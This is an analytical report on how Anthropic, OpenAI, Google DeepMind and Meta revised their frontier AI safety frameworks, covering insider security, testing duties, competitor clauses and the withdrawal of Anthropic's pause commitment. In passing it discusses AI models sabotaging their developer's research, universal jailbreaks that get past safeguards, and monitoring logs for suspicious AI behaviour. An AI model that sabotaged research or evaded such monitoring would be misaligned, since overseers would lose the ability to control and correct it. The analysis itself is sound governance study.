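Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and argued that the dangers of an ASL-3 model did not call for protection against these insiders. On weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question, than through theft. It reasoned that few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the risk. On AI research, it was worried about a model sabotaging the company's work from the inside, which could happen without anyone stealing the model.

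The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) objected on 23 May, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, pointing out that Anthropic counted any employee with any access to "systems that process model weights" as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic had not explained this phrase or said how many people it covered, and Greenblatt suspected that it could include a large share of the technical staff. He also doubted that the company could keep out organised cybercriminals, who were still on its list of attackers to guard against, if it did not have to be secure against its own employees. Criminals commonly break into a company by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access.

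Greenblatt rejected both halves of Anthropic's threat-model argument. On weapons, he argued that someone with no interest in them might steal a model because it is valuable, and the copy could then spread widely. If the thief published the weights, many people could use the model without safeguards, which was the risk Anthropic said it was worried about. On AI research, he argued that a less careful company or a hostile government could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. He had some sympathy for the view that theft mattered little for the weapons threshold, but thought it mattered a great deal for the AI research threshold.

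Anthropic's earlier text supports him on AI research. In October 2024, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up AI progress. It expected to need a higher standard that would protect the weights from theft by states, especially if progress sped up dramatically. Seven months later, it argued that the danger at the entry-level threshold generally did not depend on theft. Its view of the threat may have changed for good reasons, but the changelog does not mention the earlier expectation or explain why it no longer applied.

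The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic had been violating its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. Greenblatt reasoned that if the measures Anthropic had ready met only the new standard, it might have been in breach of the old one until the text changed. He also offered innocent explanations. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to maintain, or a last-minute review might have found a weakness that the company then covered temporarily. The changelog defends the new standard but does not explain why Anthropic adopted it in the week before the release. When a company rewrites a rule just before it applies, outsiders cannot tell whether it changed its mind or could not comply.

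One reader of Greenblatt's post defended such changes in principle, arguing that a company often understands a risk better as a decision approaches and may then honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt granted that a reasonable company might sometimes do this, but he thought much of the value of a published policy comes from letting people comment before it takes effect, which a last-minute change prevents. The reader was fairly sympathetic and suggested that policies include a public comment period. Even a few weeks of comment would have forced Anthropic to either delay Opus 4 or release it under the old standard.

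In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic recommends that all developers whose models could dramatically accelerate AI research be able to argue strongly that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use those models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for such models, however, is to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or by the AI systems themselves.

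### What ASL-3 cost Anthropic

Anthropic did put ASL-3 into effect, which the dispute over insiders can obscure. In 2023 it had predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and they became relevant after 20 months. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did not need them, but the company had begun preparing because it expected that a model released soon might need them.

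Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, although it had not shown that they were needed. The stricter rule of October 2024 was meant to work this way. It did not allow Anthropic to release the model with ASL-2 safeguards while waiting for firmer evidence.

The safeguards were expensive. Anthropic had estimated that ASL-3 security would require roughly 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. It also had to build and run the classifiers, and its researchers lost some direct access to the weights. As far as Greenblatt could tell, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to need safeguards at this level, but had much weaker ones. If so, Anthropic accepted expense and restrictions that its main competitors avoided.

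It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic would have done without a policy. But the company counts the pressure the policy put on its teams as one of its past successes, and the case supports that view. Anthropic had named the threshold and the safeguards long before it had a model that might need them, and it had the classifiers ready when the model arrived. The May revision weakened the protection against theft by employees but left the safeguards against misuse by customers unchanged.

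### OpenAI's tests

In April 2025, OpenAI narrowed its duty to test fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI had to test both its base models and versions fine-tuned for the particular misuse in question, without any safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company left the change off its list of revisions.

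The 2025 text largely supports his claim. OpenAI now says that its testers should adjust their methods to the access they expect attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning "if the weights will be released" as an example. In its change log, OpenAI describes the new approach to elicitation as "more detail" and does not mention fine-tuning. Someone who read only the log would not learn that OpenAI had dropped a requirement.

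OpenAI still requires some tests of this kind. It has to test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous questions, which it acknowledges may require a separate variant. If it lets customers fine-tune an existing model, it may also have to assess that model again. The gap concerns models that OpenAI keeps on its own servers and does not fine-tune for a particular misuse before release. The reasoning is that attackers who cannot fine-tune a model cannot use the abilities that fine-tuning could bring out. But a thief who stole the weights could fine-tune them. Anthropic, by contrast, tells its testers to assume that theft is possible.

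OpenAI's duty to test models derived from earlier ones is also limited. If it fine-tunes a model that was below the High threshold, or distils it into a smaller one, the result ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This saves OpenAI from repeating expensive tests on minor updates, but the duty to test for an unexpected increase applies only once OpenAI has seen signs of one.

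The other change concerns the kind of test. In 2025 OpenAI distinguished automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", which can include laboratory studies, attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and work by outside testers. Every model the framework covers must go through the automated tests. If its scores stay below levels OpenAI set beforehand, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. The group can ask for a deep dive if it wants more evidence, but it isn't required to.

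OpenAI's reason was that it now released better models more often than ever, because advances in reasoning could add new abilities with less training. Automated tests are quick, and a company can run the same ones on every release and compare the results. But they are only proxies. A model might do badly on written questions about laboratory work and still be good at helping someone in a laboratory. If the automated test misses this once, it will probably miss it in the next release too. Deep dives are supposed to catch such errors, but the framework calls for them periodically without setting an interval, so OpenAI can approve several models in a row on automated results alone.

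## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

The rules described so far depend on what a developer's own model can do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that its safeguards also depend on what other companies do. When it announced the revision, OpenAI wrote that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". A competitor clause like this lets a company weaken a safeguard without first rewriting its framework.

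### OpenAI's clause and its conditions

The clause in the framework is broader than the sentence in the announcement. It applies when another company develops a dangerous system, even if the system hasn't been released, and it covers both the High and Critical levels. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce that risk. OpenAI could then adjust the safeguards it requires against that kind of danger, such as help with biological weapons, but not against others.

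Suppose Wren belongs to OpenAI and has reached the High level for biological weapons. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release Wren only if safeguards brought its score down to Medium, whatever rivals were doing. Under the 2025 framework, a rival's careless release may allow OpenAI to release Wren with weaker classifiers than it would otherwise need, so the clause loosens the framework. In its change log, OpenAI says it wants to "clarify our focus on marginal risk", but this wording understates the change, because the clause gives OpenAI a new permission.

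Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with Critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does allow this, but only under several conditions.

OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival has acted as described, which means establishing that the rival's model has reached High or Critical by OpenAI's definitions and that its safeguards are not comparable. OpenAI can test a released model by sending it dangerous requests. It can find out much less about how the rival monitors accounts or protects its weights, and almost nothing about a model still in development. OpenAI acknowledged this in another context in December 2026, when, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it cited a pause in training its most capable models as a safety decision it had to take without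 knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If OpenAI usually doesn't know this, it should rarely be able to meet its own first condition, although it also decides how much evidence counts as rigorous.

OpenAI must then assess that weaker safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. The framework contains no method for this assessment and no figure for what counts as a meaningful increase. An outsider could dispute OpenAI's conclusion only if the company published its reasoning.

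OpenAI must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly. This is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but they would struggle to notice if OpenAI made an adjustment without announcing it. OpenAI also sets no deadline, so the acknowledgement could come after the release.

Finally, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to validate that claim. It doesn't say who would receive the information or whether the recipients would have to agree. The comparison could also be awkward if the rival has weaker classifiers but better security against theft. OpenAI sets no minimum margin, so being slightly more protective than a company with almost no safeguards would be enough.

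OpenAI itself judges whether each of these conditions is met. The company's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group and can decide without them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Nobody outside OpenAI has to approve an adjustment before it takes effect.

### Whether OpenAI has used it

OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause, since it would have to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and no acknowledgement has come to light. When it first placed a model at the Critical level, in September 2026, it announced stronger safeguards, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. The clause might have been useful then, but OpenAI could have invoked it only if a rival had a comparable model with weaker safeguards.

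But competitors can influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether ordinary safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' deployments, including public evidence of how well those companies protect their models. None of the four conditions applies to this judgement. If the group decided that Wren's leaky classifiers were sufficient partly because a rival's were worse, OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact it. The lack of an announcement therefore shows only that OpenAI has not openly used the clause.

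The clause may not last, because by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it had said in May remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The rules for accepting risk in OpenAI's compliance document from May include no exception based on what competitors do. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards, though the company decides what is acceptable.

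### What other developers wrote

Anthropic had an exception before OpenAI did. Its original 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions, only in consultation with governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. An ordinary commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

The policy Anthropic put into effect in October 2024 had a much wider exception, quoted by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from the risk-management organisation SaferAI. Anthropic reasoned that if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, it would add little extra risk, and it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and "invest significantly" in persuading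 the US government to regulate.

Anthropic did not promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the careless competitor's, a promise OpenAI later made, so it could in principle have just matched them. But Anthropic did promise to seek regulation, which might change how the competitor behaves, and OpenAI did not. Anthropic seems to have been able to use its exception in May 2025, but it activated ASL-3 anyway. If Greenblatt was right that OpenAI's and Google's best models were about as dangerous as Claude Opus 4 and had much weaker safeguards, Anthropic could have argued that its own extra risk was small. Anthropic set out its commitments related to competitors in an appendix in version 3.0 of its policy and kept the appendix in version 3.4.

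Google DeepMind's version 2.0, from February 2025, presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field. The company said that its own adoption of such protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, a condition that appears to be absent from the May 2024 framework. Version 3.0, from September 2025, went further. Stelling and colleagues report that it allowed Google DeepMind to justify a deployment partly by how little risk the model added relative to competitors' models. They found no such provision in version 2.0 and marked the company down for adding it.

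Meta's first framework, from February 2025, already compared its models with others. A model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the attacks Meta describes. If Wren belonged to Meta and a rival's model could already guide the same attack, Wren would not uniquely enable it, and the stricter safeguards would not apply. Meta had no earlier framework to loosen, but its rule has the widest effect of all. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. But OpenAI compares biological and chemical help with the tools of 2021, so a rival's release cannot take Wren back below the High threshold and can only affect the safeguards OpenAI requires once Wren has reached it.

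| Developer | What may depend on competitors | Date | Loosening? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All restrictions, in an extreme emergency | September 2023 | No, in the first version |
| Anthropic | The level of required safeguards | October 2024 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Adoption of its security levels | February 2025 | Apparently |
| Meta | Whether a model reaches a threshold | February 2025 | No, in the first version |
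| OpenAI | The level of required safeguards | April 2025 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Decisions to deploy a model | September 2025 | Yes |

### The argument from marginal risk

Critics sometimes underrate the case for these provisions. Suppose a rival has published the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Nobody can recall the weights, so a determined person whom Wren refuses can download that model instead, and Wren's classifiers protect nobody from that person.

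The classifiers still block some honest biologists, who may move to the rival, and then more of the world's AI use takes place under the weaker safeguards. They also need staff and computing power, and safeguards can be expensive to run. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The developer could spend that money on dangers where its safeguards still make a difference. If a safeguard is meant to prevent harm and no longer prevents any, keeping it helps the developer's reputation more than it helps the public.

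This argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but they are fairly demanding. The rival's model has to be about as good as Wren at the dangerous task. If Wren is clearly better, its classifiers still protect people by limiting attackers to the weaker model. Attackers also have to know about the rival's model and be able to use it. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons concerns novices, who may be less likely than experts to find a suitable model and run it on their own machines. Safeguards may also do more than withhold answers. If OpenAI's monitors catch somebody asking Wren about pathogens, the company can ban the account and alert the police, which is useful even when the same answer is available elsewhere.

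The argument is weakest for dangers that come from the model itself. If a rival's model is sabotaging the rival's research, letting Wren do the same at OpenAI does not make OpenAI safer, and a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger. Yet OpenAI's clause covers all three of its tracked categories, including AI self-improvement. The clause's condition about overall risk should rule out an adjustment in such a case, if OpenAI applies it strictly.

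Google DeepMind's point about security is open to a similar reply. A foreign government that wants Google DeepMind's best model has to get past Google DeepMind's security, however careless other developers are. The point does hold for a thief who wants any capable model, because the thief will take the one with the poorest protection and strong security elsewhere will achieve little.

### Four developers, one of which stops

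Even where the assumptions hold, a series of decisions that each add little risk can leave everyone worse off. In an example with invented numbers, developers A, B, C and D offer equally capable models that each block 95% of dangerous requests. A thousand people want dangerous help, and each tries all four models once. If the models refuse independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5%, so about 185 people get help.

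Then A stops blocking, and all 1,000 people get help from A's model. If B stops too, the number stays at 1,000, so B adds no risk. The same is true of C and then of D. After all four have stopped, A starts blocking 95% again, but everyone can still get help from the other three. If B, C and D had kept blocking, A's change would have brought the number back down to 185.

In reality, some people would use only the model they already have. The last column of the table shows the figures if 100 of the 1,000 do so, spread evenly among the four developers.

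| Stage | People who get help if all try every model | People who get help if 100 use only one model |
|---|---|---|
| All four block 95% | 185 | 172 |
| A stops | 1,000 | 929 |
| B stops too | 1,000 | 953 |
| C stops too | 1,000 | 976 |
| D stops too | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A resumes | 1,000 | 976 |

Developer A causes almost the whole increase, but the others make it very hard to reverse. Once all four have stopped blocking, the argument from marginal risk also gives each of them a reason not to resume. A developer that resumes alone bears the full burden and achieves little or nothing, even though all four together could stop more than 800 people.

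Suppose that B is OpenAI and follows its clause. Having to confirm A's conduct would delay B but not stop it, because anyone can send A's model some dangerous requests and read the answers. The condition about overall risk would not stop B either if everyone tries every model. In the last column, B would add about 24 people, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that is a meaningful increase, which it might well be for a weapon that could kill thousands.

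A public acknowledgement might deter B by exposing it to criticism, or it might lead a government to act against A. But B's announcement would also give C and D evidence that another developer had weakened its safeguards, which they could use to justify doing the same.

The promise to stay more protective than A prevents B from ending its blocking altogether. But OpenAI sets no minimum margin, so B could go from blocking 95% of requests to blocking 10%. If C and D did the same, and all three stayed there after A resumed blocking, 999 of the 1,000 people who try every model would still get help. If B, C and D fell only to a required minimum of 90%, about 307 would.

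The same promise offers the best chance of recovery, because OpenAI undertakes to "keep" its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Once A is blocking 95% again, B no longer meets that condition if it is still blocking 10%, and on a natural reading it would have to restore its own safeguards. OpenAI sets no deadline for this and doesn't promise to keep checking on A. The promise also binds only OpenAI. If C and D follow rules with no such condition and remain open, all 1,000 people can still go to them. Under Anthropic's former exception, B could have stopped completely, but it would also have had to press for regulation, which could also apply to C and D.

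### The critics and the developers' replies

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, both warn of this sequence. Stelling and colleagues point out that when developers measure themselves against one another, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. They say this could allow standards to weaken collectively, and suggest that developers may need a way to coordinate.

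The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) conclude that competitor conditions create an incentive for a collective race to the bottom, and attribute the problem to "all the developers" with such frameworks. They want companies to keep their promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had told Goldman and Kahn in April 2025 that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them the clause showed that nothing the company said about safety was "carved in stone".

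The four-developer example shows that the incentive is real, but there is little evidence so far that any company has used one of these clauses to act on it. Developers have loosened their frameworks mostly by rewriting them. That could change once a rival releases a highly dangerous model with poor safeguards, which is the situation the clauses are for. A clause may also have already had an effect through private judgements about baseline risk, which outsiders would have no good way of finding out.

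OpenAI anticipated the criticism in the clause itself, where it says it will stay more protective than the rival to avoid a race to the bottom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has defended flexible standards more generally. Stelling and colleagues report its argument that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. This is a fair description of the developer's problem, but the argument from marginal risk concerns the benefit to the public, and a safeguard can put its developer at a disadvantage and still protect people.

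In December 2026 OpenAI proposed common safety standards for the industry. According to InfoCom, it argued that these would let companies keep developing more capable models without disadvantaging those that take more precautions. In the example, a common standard would help only if someone could make A comply, but OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

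## Commitments to pause, and how they were withdrawn

Anthropic put a pause commitment in the first safety framework in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026.

### What Anthropic had promised

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet their safety requirements. Zvi Mowshowitz's April 2026 blog critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes the sentence from a comment by Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee defending the policy. Anthropic sometimes stated the promise less directly. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes an early statement that the safety levels "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training.

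The promise covered both release and training. If Wren reached the ASL-3 threshold and its classifiers failed to block misuse, Anthropic would have to delay the release. If Anthropic couldn't protect Wren's weights, it would have to pause training as well, because thieves can steal a model before its release. Hubinger stressed that the security requirements could force a pause on their own.

Anthropic retained the promise in version 2.2, the last before the rewrite, where it committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". This was a standard of absolute risk, so it generally didn't depend on what competitors were doing.

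The exception was the competitor clause of October 2024, which GovAI calls an escape clause. It made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but Anthropic would still have had to wait if it had reached a threshold when no careless competitor was close to doing the same.

Hubinger once predicted a substantial chance that the policy would force Anthropic to pause at some point. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, opened a prediction market on the question. The market's probability was about zero by the time Mowshowitz wrote.

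### What Anthropic put in its place

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists two sets of measures for each capability threshold. One is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other is a recommendation for the whole industry, usually that a developer should be able to make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe.

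| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers | Does Anthropic expect to meet the recommendation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous | Yes, but with no guarantee |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security | It doesn't say |
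| Sabotage by the model | Regular reports on the model's abilities, Anthropic's monitoring and the remaining risk | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Yes, but with no guarantee |
| Automated AI research | Security research, central logs, alignment assessments, better attacks on its own safeguards, and reports | A strong argument covering leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves | It expects to lead the industry but cannot guarantee safety |

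The gap between what Anthropic plans and what it recommends is widest for automated AI research. It recommends security roughly at Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND that GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level attackers. For itself, Anthropic plans to complete research projects exploring how to reach unprecedented levels of security, which it could do without reaching the level it recommends.

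Many of these plans come from a new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in which Anthropic publishes goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined. Another is to publish proposals for regulation that becomes stricter as risk increases. Anthropic says these public goals are "not hard commitments". It promises to grade its own progress openly and to try not to lower goals simply because it can't reach them. If it misses a goal, it has to report the failure but doesn't have to delay a model.

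Anthropic also promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly released model, and models used only inside the company if they could pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic has to describe the threats, the evidence about each model, and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must say so when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it believes the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable, it can now publish that finding and continue, provided it explains why, whereas the old policy would have required a pause.

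The policy requires outside review of these reports only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that a competent outside researcher couldn't judge Anthropic's conclusions. Version 3.0 defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Anthropic must then give at least one reviewer a nearly complete copy and ask for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential details. In February 2026, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, though Anthropic said it was already running trials.

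### When Anthropic still promises to delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains what is left of the pause commitment. It sets out three scenarios, and Anthropic promises a delay in two of them.

The scenario Anthropic calls "Anthropic in the lead" applies when the company has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, even if the argument is unfinished. For example, if Anthropic is six months ahead and needs nine months to fix Wren's safeguards, it must delay while its lead lasts but may then proceed before the fixes are complete.

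Anthropic also promises to delay when "competitors have strong safety measures". This applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or with one coming soon, can make strong arguments for safety, so a single competitor that cannot is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If the condition is met, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

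Under "general upleveling", Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if that safeguard is much better than its own and Anthropic could add it at a similar or lower cost. The commitment applies to any model, but Anthropic says it will not necessarily delay anything. GovAI considers the commitment a valuable addition because it rewards developers for improving on one another, and GovAI encourages other companies to copy it.

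The most likely case is a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Suppose Wren is highly capable and has leaky classifiers, and two competitors, one careful and one careless, will have similar models within two months. Anthropic's promise as leader would not apply because its lead is too small, and its promise to match careful competitors would not apply because one competitor is careless. Anthropic might have to copy the careful competitor's classifiers if that is cheap enough, but it promises no delay in this case, so it could release Wren in the meantime.

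| Situation | Does Anthropic promise a delay? | When the promise ends |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable model, clear lead | Yes | When it has a strong argument for safety, or loses its lead |
| Highly capable model, close race, all competitors demonstrably careful | Yes | When its protection is as good as theirs |
| Highly capable model, close race, one careless competitor | No | – |
| Highly capable model, close race, competitors' safeguards unknown | No | – |
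| Model that crosses only a weapons threshold | No | – |

In the close race, Anthropic would still have to keep its ASL-3 protections and report the absolute risk. If it justified the release by comparison with competitors, it would have to explain that comparison and what it had done to encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, it would also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. GovAI points out that the policy leaves unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to carry out even its own plans.

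Uncertainty about competitors also favours going ahead. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. But each promise to delay requires clear or strong evidence, so a developer that knows little about its competitors will usually find that neither promise applies. Under the October 2024 rules on testing, by contrast, doubt about a model's abilities counted against release.

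As the last row of the table shows, both promises depend on a model being highly capable, which Anthropic currently judges only by the model's effect on AI research. Suppose Wren could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen but did little to speed up AI research. Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3 protections, but the appendix would not require it to wait for stronger ones, even if Anthropic were a year ahead of every competitor.

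In a close race with a careless competitor, Anthropic's obligations changed less than many headlines suggested, because it could probably have used its old exception. The duties attached to that exception also resemble those in the new Risk Reports. The change is larger when Anthropic would be the first to reach a threshold, when its model would add a lot of risk, or when it doesn't know how careful its competitors are. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the old text read like a provision for emergencies, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach a dangerous level first unless the other developers hold back too. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline, from a high level of safeguards that Anthropic could lower if others were careless to a lower level that it will raise if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

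### Changes after February 2026

Anthropic kept the three scenarios in all four later versions up to July 2026. In April, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This statement of intent is welcome, but Anthropic could consider a pause and decide against it without breaking its word.

The bigger changes concern the definition of a highly capable model, which determines when the promises of delay can apply. In version 3.1, Anthropic tied this definition to a revised threshold for automated AI research. A developer reaches the threshold if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress, plausibly because of automation, is running at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

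Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the conditions for the second route stricter. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. Anthropic must consider further acceleration likely, whereas version 3.1 required only that it be possible.

Suppose AI used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Research has since become harder, and the rate would have fallen to 5 points without AI's help, but with that help it stays at 10. This is double the rate expected without AI, so it meets this part of the test under version 3.1. It does not meet the test under version 3.4, which also requires the rate to reach 20, double the earlier rate.

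Anthropic says that it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that a steady rate may stay steady. This is a reasonable account of the threshold's purpose, but the change still loosens the framework because it narrows the circumstances in which Anthropic promises a delay or has to seek outside review. Anthropic explains the new definition in its changelog but doesn't mention this effect.

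Anthropic also narrowed which internal models its Risk Reports must cover. Version 3.0 required including an internal model if it posed significantly greater risks under any of the thresholds, including those for weapons. By version 3.4, this was required only for greater risks from AI research or from a misaligned model. The change makes some sense because outsiders can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon unless they steal the model.

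In November 2026, Anthropic declared the AI research threshold met, so the two promises of delay may now apply, depending on what Anthropic knows about its competitors. Later that month it paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed a training run by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week delay as a proactive step. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This statement is broader than anything in the appendix because it doesn't depend on competitors, but Amodei made it in an essay, so he can change his mind without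 revising the policy.

### The case for withdrawing the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company had made a U-turn. Semafor notes that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' help.

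Anthropic goes further than the argument from marginal risk by also claiming that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, so a pause would do harm. That could be true, but it is hard to test, and Anthropic benefits from the claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that a company that believes this will never find a good time to leave the race. Anthropic could answer that it still promises to wait when it has a clear lead, but companies at the frontier may rarely be sure they have one.

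Anthropic's second argument is that its test results were too ambiguous to persuade governments and other companies to act, as it had hoped would happen when a model crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but by the time it ended, more powerful models were available and the results were still unclear.

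Ambiguous tests also create a bad incentive, according to GovAI's account of the company's reasoning. If declaring a threshold crossed would trigger a pause or very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, sets out the reasoning at length in an essay.

Events in 2026 give this argument some support. In February, under the old rules, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for AI research, but admitted that it was hard to be sure. In November, under rules that required much less of the company once a threshold was met, it declared its new threshold met. Its models had improved a great deal in between, so the looser requirements may not be the reason. If a declaration is easier to make because it obliges the company to do less, the public gets a more honest warning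 but less protection.

The third argument is that nobody knows enough to write good rules years in advance. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Karnofsky thinks companies will choose some binding commitments badly and regret them, and that Anthropic had already done so. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, said the original approach of exact thresholds and fixed safeguards distorted priorities and did little to reduce risk. Anthropic points out that RAND considers its own highest security standard, Security Level 5, "currently not possible" and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

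This is the best argument for replacing lists of controls, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to give up its commitment to pause. A company could promise to wait until it can make a strong argument for safety, without specifying any controls. Anthropic makes this promise for when it has a clear lead. For other cases, it has to rely on the argument about competitors.

Karnofsky wrote that the situation might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. One commenter replied that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, and that Anthropic should say loudly that competition is forcing it to abandon good policies. GovAI argues more mildly that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. GovAI judges that Anthropic's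 efforts have lagged behind.

### The charge of a broken promise

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. His evidence is largely what employees had said about the policy. When a critic complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not reading the policy. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. A board member quoted in Semafor used the same image in 2026 to describe what the new policy avoids.

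Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI governance, asked Thomas whether Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people who worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments might have accepted stricter rules. Thomas thought the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic and many of its staff had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself in that criticism. But he rejected the claim about regulation. He thought the voluntary policy was meant to make stricter rules easier to put into law, and that it was better to discover the rules' faults in a company policy than in a statute.

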